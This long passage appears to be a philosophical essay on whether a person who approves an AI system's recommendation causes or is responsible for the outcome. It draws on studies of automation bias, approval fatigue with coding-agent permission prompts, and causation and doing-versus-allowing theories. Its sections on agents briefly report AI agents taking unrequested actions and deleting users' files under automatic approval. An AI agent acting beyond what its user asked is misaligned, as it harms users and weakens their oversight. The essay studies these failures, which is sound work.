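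Recent experiments suggest that AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered obscure questions about films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI system nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI system to consult, and 6% when they did. The officer can likewise hold off on every screen except A, by asking for evidence or leaving the case waiting.

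In the last experiment the advice appeared on the screen whether or not anyone wanted it, as a workplace recommendation usually does. People declined to answer 35% of the questions without advice and 1% with it. When they earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, the figures were 39% and 7%. The penalty helped a little, but most of the effect remained. In an earlier experiment without money at stake, access to advice cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on the researchers' scale. The questions were film trivia, and people may take more care with benefits decisions, where a stranger's income is at stake. But these participants faced no audit or lawsuit for ignoring the advice, so the institutional consequences of overruling it cannot explain why they took it.

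### Approval fatigue

An AI agent carries out a task itself, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask permission before each step, so a user can face more requests for approval in an afternoon than a bail judge faces in a week. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer many such requests.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. This is weak evidence that they approve without checking, because most prompts concern routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The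 blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a dummy environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so real users might do better. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. But even early in a session, about five in six testers let the dangerous command through, so fatigue built up during the session can explain only some of the failures.

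The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A plan describes what the agent is about to do in terms that a user can compare with what she wanted. It also arrives once, when she expects to make a decision, whereas permission prompts interrupt her in the middle of something else.

Developers describe their own habits more generously. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. But 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. One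 interviewee complained that reading everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Some users stop reading what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions went ahead under automatic approval, in some cases because the user had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything without asking. A user who does this has decided to allow a whole class of actions without considering the particular command that deletes her files.

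In 31 of the reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. The prompt doesn't show that code, so even reading the prompt carefully would not reveal the danger.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) came close to testing whether fewer prompts produce better decisions, as they should if fatigue were the whole problem. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data,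 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. That group then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.

The rule-setting group saw fewer prompts but approved more of the unrequested actions that reached them, 66.8% compared with 40.3%. Some of this gap arose because people who had chosen "never" for a category did not see those prompts. But even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead. The two groups were not perfectly comparable, since Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-setting group, but a difference this large is hard to explain if fatigue was the main cause. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, so the rules decided little in advance. They may still have felt protected by the rules, though the experiment did not test this.

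Some people may also have approved actions because they agreed with them. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The user had not requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Only 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

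## Does the person who approves cause the outcome?

People approve recommendations because they agree with them, fear blame for a bad override, or have stopped reading the prompts. Knowing the reason doesn't settle whether the approval caused the outcome. When the claimant's benefit stopped, the officer may have been one of the causes, or she may merely have failed to prevent it.

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The officer's conduct passes the test on every screen. On screen A, the payments would have continued if she had objected before 5 p.m. On screen B, they would have continued if she had not clicked,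 because the case would have waited. On C and D, she could have selected another option.

The AI system's recommendation is a cause on only some of them. On A and B, it is a cause because nothing would have stopped without it. On C, it is a cause only if the officer would otherwise have chosen differently. On D, it is not a cause, because she had already recorded "stop" when she saw it.

### Silence on screen A

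The but-for test counts too many things as causes. The payments would also have continued if a cleaner had noticed the case on the officer's screen and pressed "object", so the cleaner's failure to do that counts as a cause. Halpern gives a similar example of a hospital with 100 doctors, where the one responsible for a patient forgets to give him his medicine. Any of the other 99 could have given it, so their failures count as causes too.

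Some philosophers deny that omissions cause anything. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) describes four positions using the example of a neighbour who does not water a homeowner's flowers during a hot spell, and the flowers die. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore hold that the weather killed the flowers, not the neighbour's omission. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count the omission as a genuine cause, while Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give it a secondary status. Sarah McGrath thinks the answer depends on whether the neighbour had a duty to water the flowers.

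Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that "cause" covers two relations between events: dependence, where the second event would not have happened without the first, and production, where the first event helps to bring the second about. On screen A, the timer and the software produce the stop. The officer contributes nothing to that process, but the stop still depends on her silence.

So two people can agree on every fact about screen A and disagree about whether the reviewer caused the loss. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that no existing theory gives a complete analysis of causation, though some help distinguish several useful concepts of it. For a human check on an AI system, dependence is the more useful concept. The office employs a reviewer so that wrongful stops will depend on what she does, so when one gets through, it is natural to ask what part she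 played.

### What the click does on screen B

On Screen B the officer does something, but whether the click causes the stop is less simple than it looks. The system has recommended the stop and would carry it out, except that a hold blocks every recommendation until a human confirms it. The click removes the hold, so the officer prevents something from preventing the stop. Philosophers call this double prevention, and some of them deny that it is causation.

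Their best-known example is a story of Hall's. Billy is flying to bomb a target. An enemy pilot, Newt, would have shot him down, but Newt's plane malfunctions and explodes. Billy destroys the target without ever knowing about Newt. The destruction depends on the malfunction, yet the malfunction doesn't seem to have caused it. The malfunction may have happened hundreds of miles away, with no chain of events running from it to the target. The only link between the two is Newt's attack, which never happened.

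By contrast, Schaffer argues in *Causation by Disconnection* that causation does not need a physical connection between cause and effect. In one of his cases, pulling a gun's trigger moves aside a catch, called the sear, that was holding back a spring. This is double prevention, because pulling the trigger removes something that was preventing the gun from firing. A bullet in the heart also kills by double prevention, since it stops the heart from preventing the brain's death from lack of oxygen. If double prevention were never causation, people who shot others dead would not have caused their deaths.

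Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, thinks both sides are right about their own examples. Newt never began to stop Billy, while the sear had been holding back the spring for as long as the gun was cocked. Skow calls the first kind of case "blocking" and the second "interrupting", and argues that only interrupting is causation. The objections to double prevention don't apply to interrupting, because the sear touches the spring, leaving no gap between them, and its ceasing to push is a change rather than a mere absence.

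By Skow's test, the officer's click is a cause if the software had a stop ready to go and the hold was keeping it back. If the program instead does nothing until the click arrives, the click sends the instruction that starts the process. That is ordinary causation, so the officer is a cause in either case.

The test is less convincing when somebody blocks a safeguard on purpose. Suppose the officer on screen A has read page two and is about to object. At 4:50 p.m. her manager, who wants the stop to go through, calls her into a long meeting. She had not yet begun to prevent anything, so by Skow's account the manager is not a cause of the stop. Skow accepts a similar result for a real judge, Tally, who had a telegraph operator withhold a warning from a man whose killers were on their way. A person can do something terrible without being a cause in this sense, which is a reason to doubt that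 "she didn't cause it" settles whether the officer is responsible.

### A second reviewer in reserve

In a variant of screen B, any recommendation the officer refuses goes to a second reviewer, who would have approved this one. The officer approves it herself, so he never sees the file. Her approval now fails the but-for test, because the benefit would have stopped even if she had refused. Yet the payments stopped because of her click, and the second reviewer is not a better candidate for the cause, since he did nothing.

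Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case with the same structure, in which an assassin poisons a drink while a backup assassin stands ready. They analyse it with a definition of causation that Halpern published with the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 2005. The definition describes a situation by variables and by equations for what would happen if somebody changed them. For the benefits office, let *O* be 1 if the officer approves and 0 if she refuses, and let *R* be 1 if the second reviewer is ready to approve. Let *S* be 1 if he does approve and *P* be 1 if the payments stop. Then:

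*S* = (1 − *O*) × *R*

*P* = max(*O*, *S*)

The first equation means that he approves only if he is ready and she has refused. The second means that one approval is enough to stop the payments. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it when we hold certain other facts fixed.

| Situation | *O* | *R* | *S* | Do the payments stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
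| The officer refuses and the second reviewer responds | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The officer refuses, keeping fixed that he did not approve | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The but-for test compares only the first two rows. The Halpern-Pearl definition also allows the third, which shows that the outcome depends on the officer's approval when the backup is not in play, so the approval is a cause under that definition.

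Without limits on what one may change, the definition would also count the second reviewer's readiness as a cause. If the officer had refused, the stop would have depended on his readiness, but only through an approval that he never actually gave. The definition requires a cause to bring about the outcome even when the steps in between keep their actual values. With *O* = 0 and *S* held at its actual value of 0, the payments continue however ready he was, so his readiness is not a cause.

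The same method is harder to accept on screen A. Suppose the second reviewer would have overturned any objection from the officer. If we hold fixed the fact that he overturned nothing, the stop depends on her silence, so her silence counts as a cause. But an objection would not have prevented the stop, and she took no part in producing it. In this one case, those who deny that omissions can be causes seem to have the stronger argument.

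The backup also shows the difference between causing an outcome and controlling it. The second reviewer resembles Black in Frankfurt's story, who stands by and never has to interfere. If the control condition requires that the officer could have changed the outcome by deciding differently, she fails it on both screens, even though she caused the stop on screen B. Under this strict reading, an office could excuse every reviewer by giving each one a compliant colleague as a backup.

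Courts can reach the same answer about screen B with the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events and conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. The officer's approval, together with software that acts on approvals, was sufficient to stop the benefit. The software alone was not, and the second reviewer's approval cannot be added to the set because it never happened. Richard Wright, a legal scholar, developed the test from earlier work by Hart and Tony Honoré. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) reports that academics generally accept the test, as do a growing number of the courts that learn of it, though he is assessing the reception of his own work.

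Halpern objects that nobody has defined "sufficient". With the second reviewer standing by, the benefit was going to stop whatever the officer did, so the reviewer's readiness looks sufficient by itself and would count as a cause. Wright faced a similar problem with a woman who drinks poisoned tea but is shot dead before the poison works. He answered that the poison causes death only if she is still alive when it takes effect. Likewise, the second reviewer's readiness could stop the benefit only if the file reached him. That is the right result, but Halpern believes that a general definition of sufficiency will need structural equations like the ones above. Sander Beckers has since built a definition that uses them, according to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), so the two approaches are less opposed than they once seemed.

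### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures responsibility by degree, unlike the yes-or-no answers so far. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make that person's decision decisive. Anyone who is not a cause has a degree of 0. A sole approver's decision is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1.

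Suppose instead that an 11-member panel votes on whether to stop the benefit. If all 11 vote to stop it, no member could have changed the result alone. A member's vote would have decided the result only if five of the others had voted the other way, making the vote 6 to 5.

| Vote to stop the benefit | Other votes that must switch (*k*) | Degree for each member who voted to stop it |
|---|---|---|
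| 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 9 to 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 7 to 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers do not add up to a fixed total. After a 6 to 5 vote, each of the six people in the majority has a degree of 1, so a court could not use the figures to divide compensation. Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, which would give each member of the unanimous panel 1/32.

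It is also debatable whether each member of a unanimous panel is a cause. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that when two rocks hit a window at once, each is a cause of its shattering. By the same reasoning, each vote would be a cause. But Halpern later tightened his definition, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), to allow holding other facts fixed only as they actually were. Under that definition, a single vote on an 11-member panel is not a cause, because changing it still leaves a majority of 10 to 1. Six votes together are a cause, and each vote is only part of one. Halpern admits that he knows no way to prove any of these definitions right.

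When the officer has a backup, her degree of responsibility depends on which scenarios we allow. If the second reviewer could have received the file and unexpectedly not approved it, the officer's degree is 1. If we consider that too far-fetched, we must first change his readiness to approve, and her degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in their example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle.

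The formula is easy to misuse, because adding reviewers lowers each person's degree of responsibility. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each member has a degree of 1/501. Extra reviewers make a mistake less likely if they judge independently. But suppose all 11 panel members saw the same AI recommendation and would have followed it whichever way it went. If it had been "continue", they would have voted the other way, so the recommendation has a degree of 1, while each person who approved it has a degree of 1/6. In that case the panel adds nothing to the system's judgement, even though it looks like a safeguard.

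Chockler and Halpern also define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should expect before acting, averaged over the situations she thinks possible. If the officer believes that one recommended stop in 100 rests on a mix-up, her degree of blame for wrongly stopping a benefit is 1/100 × 1, or 0.01. If she had read page two, it would have been close to 1. The definition restates the knowledge condition but does not settle the hard part, which is whether to use the beliefs she had or those she should have had. By design, it also leaves out intentions and the merits of the alternatives, and Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a measure of moral responsibility.

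### Departures from what is normal

Equations cannot determine the causes of an outcome in every case. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest and somebody also drops a match. Either is enough to burn the forest, and each seems to be a cause of the fire. Now suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the person who drinks it survives. The equations have the same form, since she survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, but the antidote does not seem to have saved her.

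Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. "Normal" covers what usually happens as well as what morality, law or an organisation's policy requires. An event counts as a cause only if the outcome fails to occur in some situation at least as normal as what actually happened. The more normal that situation is, the more strongly the event counts as a cause. This makes causation a matter of degree and fits experiments in which people see rule-breakers as more of a cause than rule-followers.

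Ranking situations by how normal they are rules out the cleaner's silence as a cause of the stop, because a situation in which the cleaner objects is much less normal than what happened. The officer's job is to check files, so a situation in which she reads page two and objects is at least as normal as one in which she says nothing, and her silence is therefore a cause. Someone who accepts the same equations but agrees with Beebee and Moore can rank not acting as always more normal than acting, and then neither silence is a cause.

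It also helps with cases where several people are at fault. In a standard legal example, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, Anne is a cause in both cases, but a malicious Bob is more of a cause than she is, because malice is further from normal than negligence. Similarly, if the officer had seen that the dates of birth differed and approved the stop out of spite, she would be more of a cause than the engineers whose software made the faulty match.

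What usually happens can differ from what ought to happen. In an office where everyone approves without reading, leaving page two unread is usual but still a breach of duty. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which should count for more. They consider a neighbour whom the homeowner asked to water the flowers but who is known to be unreliable, and ask whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. They suspect that the neighbour is no less culpable, but that people would see her as less of a cause and shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who relied on her.

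### Can a setting change who caused the harm?

If normality affects causation, whoever sets a default might seem able to change who caused a harm by changing the setting. A manager could make "Approve" the default, declare approval normal, and so make the officer's click less of a cause. Halpern raises the general worry that anyone building a causal model could defeat any causal claim by ranking what happened as more normal than every alternative.

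Part of the answer is that a ticked box determines only what the form will record. The norm for what the officer should do before recording it comes from her duties, which may be the same on every screen. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that falls below the legal standard, which can count as a cause of a death in a crash. A manufacturer could not change that by making weak belts common.

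Defaults can still shift what people do, and if enough officers stop reading, approving unread files becomes normal in the statistical sense. The manager might also rewrite the manual so that officers need not open page two. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that rankings of what is normal are open to argument, and a lawyer who relies on one must defend it. The claimant's lawyer could say that a rule telling reviewers they need not review is itself abnormal. If that argument succeeds, rewriting the manual makes the manager a more prominent cause, as well as making the officer a less prominent one.

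Other settings change the facts. Moving the office from screen B to screen A changes what happens when an officer does nothing, so it isn't odd that causation changes too. On both screens, though, the stop depends on what the officer does. The objection is a bigger problem for those who think that only production is causation. They must accept that the manager could change the screen overnight and the officer would no longer be a cause, even with the same file on her desk and the same page unread. They can still hold her responsible for a loss that she allowed without causing, but then the change of screen excuses her only if allowing a loss is less serious than causing it.

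## Is approving a default morally the same as choosing it?

If the officer's blame depended on which screen she used, her manager could reduce it overnight by changing a setting. Many people would find that absurd, and their reaction suggests an argument that approving a default is morally the same as choosing it:

1. The approver knows what will follow if she approves, or can readily find out.
2. She can refuse at small cost.
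3. Blame depends on a person's control, her knowledge and the attitude she shows, and not on which option somebody set in advance.
4. So a person who approves a default bears the same responsibility as one who chooses the same option unprompted.

No premise in the argument establishes that the person who approves a default shows the same attitude as the person who chooses the outcome. An official who stops a man's benefit out of dislike shows malice, while one who approves the same decision without reading it shows only indifference. Sometimes the person who chooses shows the better attitude. An official who studies the whole file and misjudges it has taken the claimant more seriously than one who approves a recommendation without reading the file.

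The fair comparison is therefore between people with the same attitude. On screen B the officer confirms a pre-selected "Approve", and on screen D she records "stop" before seeing any recommendation. She doesn't turn to page two on either screen. If the argument is sound, she is equally to blame in both cases.

### What the approver can find out

The officer can easily find out what she is approving, because page two is in the file. Other approvers find this harder, because whoever builds the system chooses what they see.

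In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, who uses a hiring system. The system recommends rejecting an applicant, April, because it is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons. Herbert reasonably believes that the system has no such bias because it has passed accreditation, and he rejects her. On their view, people are responsible for an act under a given description only if they were in a position to know that the description applied. Herbert is therefore responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

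If Herbert had turned April down on his own because of her race and gender, he would have been much better placed to know what he was doing, though people do miss their own biases. So approving and choosing can differ in what a person can know, because someone who approves a recommendation may never see the reasons behind it. Even a partial explanation would help. If the system listed April's college, hobbies and zip code as decisive, Herbert might recognise a historically Black college and a mainly Black neighbourhood, and become suspicious.

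One reply is that people who cannot see a system's reasons usually know that they cannot. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, describes a parent deciding whether to adopt an animal she has never seen. An AI system classifies a photo of it and reports how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf photo used to build it had snow. If the parent adopts the animal because of that report, she may sincerely intend to accept the blame if it bites a child, but she has done nothing to make sure it isn't a wolf. Babushkina argues that anyone who acts on an AI system's output has a duty to ask first whether it is a good reason for acting, and that people who skip this step may be relying on luck.

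The duty is reasonable, but Herbert had arguably met it by relying on the accreditation, since we cannot expect every manager to audit the software. The first premise is false for approvers like him. They have an excuse that the benefits officer lacks, and they bear less responsibility than someone who discriminates unprompted.

### What it costs to refuse

Refusing a recommendation may take one click, but a bad override can have worse consequences for the person who made it than the same mistake made without a recommendation. Someone who decides alone doesn't face that added risk, so the approver had a harder choice and ought to be blamed a little less. How much less depends on what the person affected by the decision stands to lose. For example, a judge who jails a defendant she would otherwise release, to avoid an awkward news story, makes the defendant spend weeks in jail to protect herself.

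Checking also takes time. Reading page two takes a minute, but reading it in 200 files takes more than three hours. An officer who cannot read them all has to choose which to read, and whether she deserves blame depends partly on how she chooses. Skipping page two is easier to defend in a file about a change of address than in one that will stop somebody's income.

Whether a burden excuses someone may also depend on whether she does harm or merely allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's view that we can expect people to bear greater burdens to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater burdens to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. If they are right, a risk of reprimand that would not excuse the officer for recording "stop" on screen D might partly excuse her silence on screen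 A.

### Doing harm and allowing it

According to the third premise, blame does not depend on which option is the default. But the default can determine whether the officer stops the benefit or lets it stop, and many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it.

In 1975 James Rachels argued that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another man plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the first man behaved no worse than the second.

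Frances Kamm, who defends the distinction, denies that the two men are morally equivalent. She thinks that if killing one of them could bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill the man who drowned him but not the man who watched. Shelly Kagan, although a critic of the distinction, points out that a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another.

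Warren Quinn replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that an unjustified case of either can be equally bad. Similarly, the police need less justification to enter a home than a neighbour does, but an unjustified police break-in is no better than a neighbour's. Since nothing justifies stopping the wrong man's benefit, Quinn could accept that the officer does harm on one screen and allows it on another, and still blame her equally for both.

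The distinction between approving an action and not stopping it matters more when a harmful action would also do some good. Suppose a flood-control system recommends opening a gate, which would flood one farm but save two others. If Quinn is right, an engineer who has to approve the opening needs a stronger justification than one who declines to stop it.

The reasons for thinking that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing harm also apply poorly to someone whose job is to prevent it. Fiona Woollard argues that our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if other people may not harm them and we need not always use them for other people's benefit. That explains why a passer-by may sometimes refuse to help. But the officer has already agreed to spend her working hours checking files, so she cannot object that reading page two would impose on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy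 gives the related example of parents who fail to feed their children, who are not judged less harshly because they allowed harm rather than did it.

Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024), in *Agency without Action*, discuss people who knowingly fail to act, such as bystanders to a crime. Their test is whether the person could have intervened and was required to. The officer meets both conditions on screen A. She did not know about the mix-up, though, so her knowing omission was the failure to check the file.

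### When silence is harmless and when it isn't

On screen A, harm proceeds unless the officer stops it, while on screen B, nothing happens until she clicks. Philosophers disagree about where allowing harm ends and doing harm begins, even though it may seem obvious that she allows it on screen A and does it on screen B.

Philippa Foot looks at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person who starts the sequence or keeps it going does harm, while one who removes an obstacle to it or fails to stop it allows harm. Jonathan Bennett asks how many of the ways the person could have behaved would have led to the harm, and if most of them would, she allowed it. Quinn asks whether her most direct contribution was an action. Woollard asks whether an unbroken chain of substantial facts (roughly, things that happen rather than things that are absent) runs from the person to the harm. She adds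 that a missing barrier can be part of such a chain if the barrier belonged to the victim. Applied to the officer, their accounts give these results:

| Account | Silence on screen A | Click on screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allowing | Doing if the click starts the process, allowing if it only lifts a hold |
| Bennett | Allowing | Doing |
| Quinn | Usually allowing | Doing |
| Woollard | Allowing | Doing if the click starts the process, or if the hold belongs to the claimant |

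On Bennett's account, the default almost by itself determines whether the officer does harm or allows it. Whether she opens another file, goes to lunch or rings a colleague before 5 p.m., the benefit will stop on screen A and continue on screen B. Bennett concludes that the distinction has no moral importance of its own, since it is hard to see why the number of other things a person could have done should matter. He thinks what matters is how hard the harm was to avoid. People who allow harm often could have prevented it only with difficulty, but the officer needed only to read a page and click "object". He calls it a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" like "I had nothing to do with it".

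Suppose dust will settle on an electrical contact and set off a bomb unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so Bennett has to classify Henry's sitting still as doing harm, although most people would say that Henry allowed it. Someone who rejects Bennett's line between doing and allowing harm for this reason can still accept his point about the officer, which depends only on how easily she could have prevented the loss.

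Quinn's account has an exception that fits AI systems. Suppose you are on a train to rescue some drowning people, and you see a man tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to get where it is going. Quinn thinks you kill the man, because the train acts as your agent. By the same reasoning, an officer who lets the stop go through because it will help her office meet a savings target does harm by staying silent. If she had merely forgotten about the case, she would only have allowed the harm.

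The click on screen B is harder to classify if it only lifts a hold. Jeff McMahan compares two cases of removing a protection. In the first, a woman learns that her accountant is about to give a tenth of her income to save people in a poor village, and she phones to cancel the payment. In the second, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper, while the woman only allows the villagers to die. In his view, removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs more from her or has not yet begun to work. The hold on the claimant's payments is more like the net. The officer did not provide it, it stays in place without her help, and it is already protecting the claimant, so she does harm if she lifts it.

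So on most of these accounts, the officer needs a stronger justification for clicking on screen B than for staying silent on screen A. If so, a default of no action protects claimants whose cases nobody reviews, and it also means that anyone who wants to stop a payment needs a stronger justification. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that has this kind of default. The system may put people in a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own".

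For a family applying for food aid, however, an application left unread can be as bad as a rejection. The software has done nothing irreversible, but the family still has no food. Whether a default is harmless depends on what people have while they wait. The benefits claimant keeps his income on screen B because he was already receiving it, but a new applicant would get nothing until somebody clicked.

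Some critics suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing harm comes from how people describe outcomes. In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the plan with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Perhaps people object more to doing harm than to allowing it because they see the first as causing a loss and the second as failing to provide a gain.

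Kamm replies that the distinction between doing and allowing harm survives when everyone faces a loss. It still seems wrong to drive over one healthy person to get five others to hospital before poisonous snakes arrive. She also holds that, in ordinary cases, the right baseline for telling doing from allowing is what would happen if the person did not intervene. That baseline works well for natural threats such as rivers and snakes, but somebody has chosen what happens if the officer does not intervene on her screen. Kamm's baseline would therefore let the manager decide whether the officer does harm or allows it, which is the result that made the equivalence argument attractive. Woollard may have a way out, because she holds that how the distinction applies to people who use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist. An office could adopt the norm that a reviewer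 who lets a stop through counts as having made it.

### Making a plan and letting one pass

Even if the officer is as much to blame as someone who chose the stop unprompted, the plan behind it was not hers. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish the immediate reason for an act, such as sending an email, from the plans and values behind many acts. Their example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle dozens of messages an hour. She decides beforehand what is confidential, which requests to decline and what the agent should pass on to her, rather than approving each reply, and she revises these rules after seeing how the agent behaves. In their view, she must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions.

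The benefits officer is in nearly the opposite position, because she approves one act but had no say in the policy. If the claimant's sister asks why the office thought the earnings were his, the officer can answer. But she did not decide that undeclared earnings should stop a benefit at once rather than lead to a letter asking for an explanation.

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, describes an "attributability-gap", which arises when a tool builds in values that strongly influence a decision and that its user has not endorsed. For example, Susan, a recruiter, wants a balanced team and is wary of workaholics. Her software ranks applicants, but she cannot tell how it weighs experience against other skills. If she follows the ranking, the decision is less hers than if she had understood and accepted those weights. Showing her only facts would reduce the problem but not remove it, because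 developers also make value judgements when they decide what to measure and which data to use.

Most officials who decide without a recommendation also apply rules they did not write. A judge who follows a sentencing statute has not chosen its values, and Zeiser accepts that some reliance on other people's judgements is unavoidable. But the judge can read the statute, explain it to the defendant and say where she thinks it is too harsh, while Susan cannot do this with weights she has never seen.

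The gap weakens Susan's claim to have authored the decision, but she can still deserve blame for relying carelessly on the software. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on Edna Ullmann-Margalit's similar contrast between opting for a future and drifting into it through inertia or procedure. Ji mainly discusses decisions such as choosing a career, where someone who accepts an AI system's top-ranked path may seem to have opted for it when they only drifted into it. The officer on screen A also drifts, but the claimant bears the consequences, and the officer's job was to prevent cases from being decided that way.

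### When the outcome was certain anyway

Suppose again that a second reviewer would approve any benefit stop the officer refuses. The officer approves this one without reading it, for her own reasons, and never learns about the second reviewer. Can we blame her, given that the benefit would have stopped anyway?

Frances Howard-Snyder gives an example that offers a reason to think approving a default is morally the same as choosing it. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Hans's readiness does not make what Franz did any less wrong. Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black supports the same conclusion. In a common version, Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote for candidate A if he leans towards anyone else. Jones votes for A of his own accord, so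 the chip does nothing, and he seems responsible for his vote.

Omissions seem to work differently. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* (Swenson, 2016) discusses John, who sees a child drowning and is too lazy to help. Unknown to John, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. He is a bad person, but he does not seem responsible for failing to save the child, because he could not have done it. Yet the sharks, like Black's chip, never actually intervened.

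Swenson connects the two stories with intermediate cases:

- The sharks are in a pen, and an evil observer would have released them if John had jumped in.
- There are no sharks, but the observer would have given John an irresistible urge to stay on the beach if he had seriously considered a rescue.
- John saves the child, and a kindly observer would have given him an irresistible urge to do so if he had seriously considered refusing.

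The last case has the same structure as Jones's vote. Swenson sees no principled place to draw a line between the first case and the last, so if John is excused because of the sharks, it is doubtful that Jones is responsible for his vote.

In *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, however, Randolph Clarke proposes that a person is responsible for not doing something only if she could have done it had she intended to. He imposes no such requirement on actions. If Clarke is right, the officer on screen B can be responsible for stopping the claimant's benefit despite the second reviewer. But if the second reviewer would have reversed any objection she made on screen A, she would not be responsible for failing to save the benefit there.

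The same conduct can be both an action and an omission. Swenson points out that when Jones votes for A, he also refrains from voting for B, and it would be strange if he were responsible for one and not the other. Cyr (2016), in *Moral responsibility for actions and omissions*, argues that treating the two differently leads to a contradiction in some cases where an omission is identical to an action. An approval may be one of those cases, because when the officer clicks "Approve", she also declines to ask the claimant for evidence. If these are the same event, and asking would have made no difference, Clarke's rule could make her both responsible and not responsible for it.

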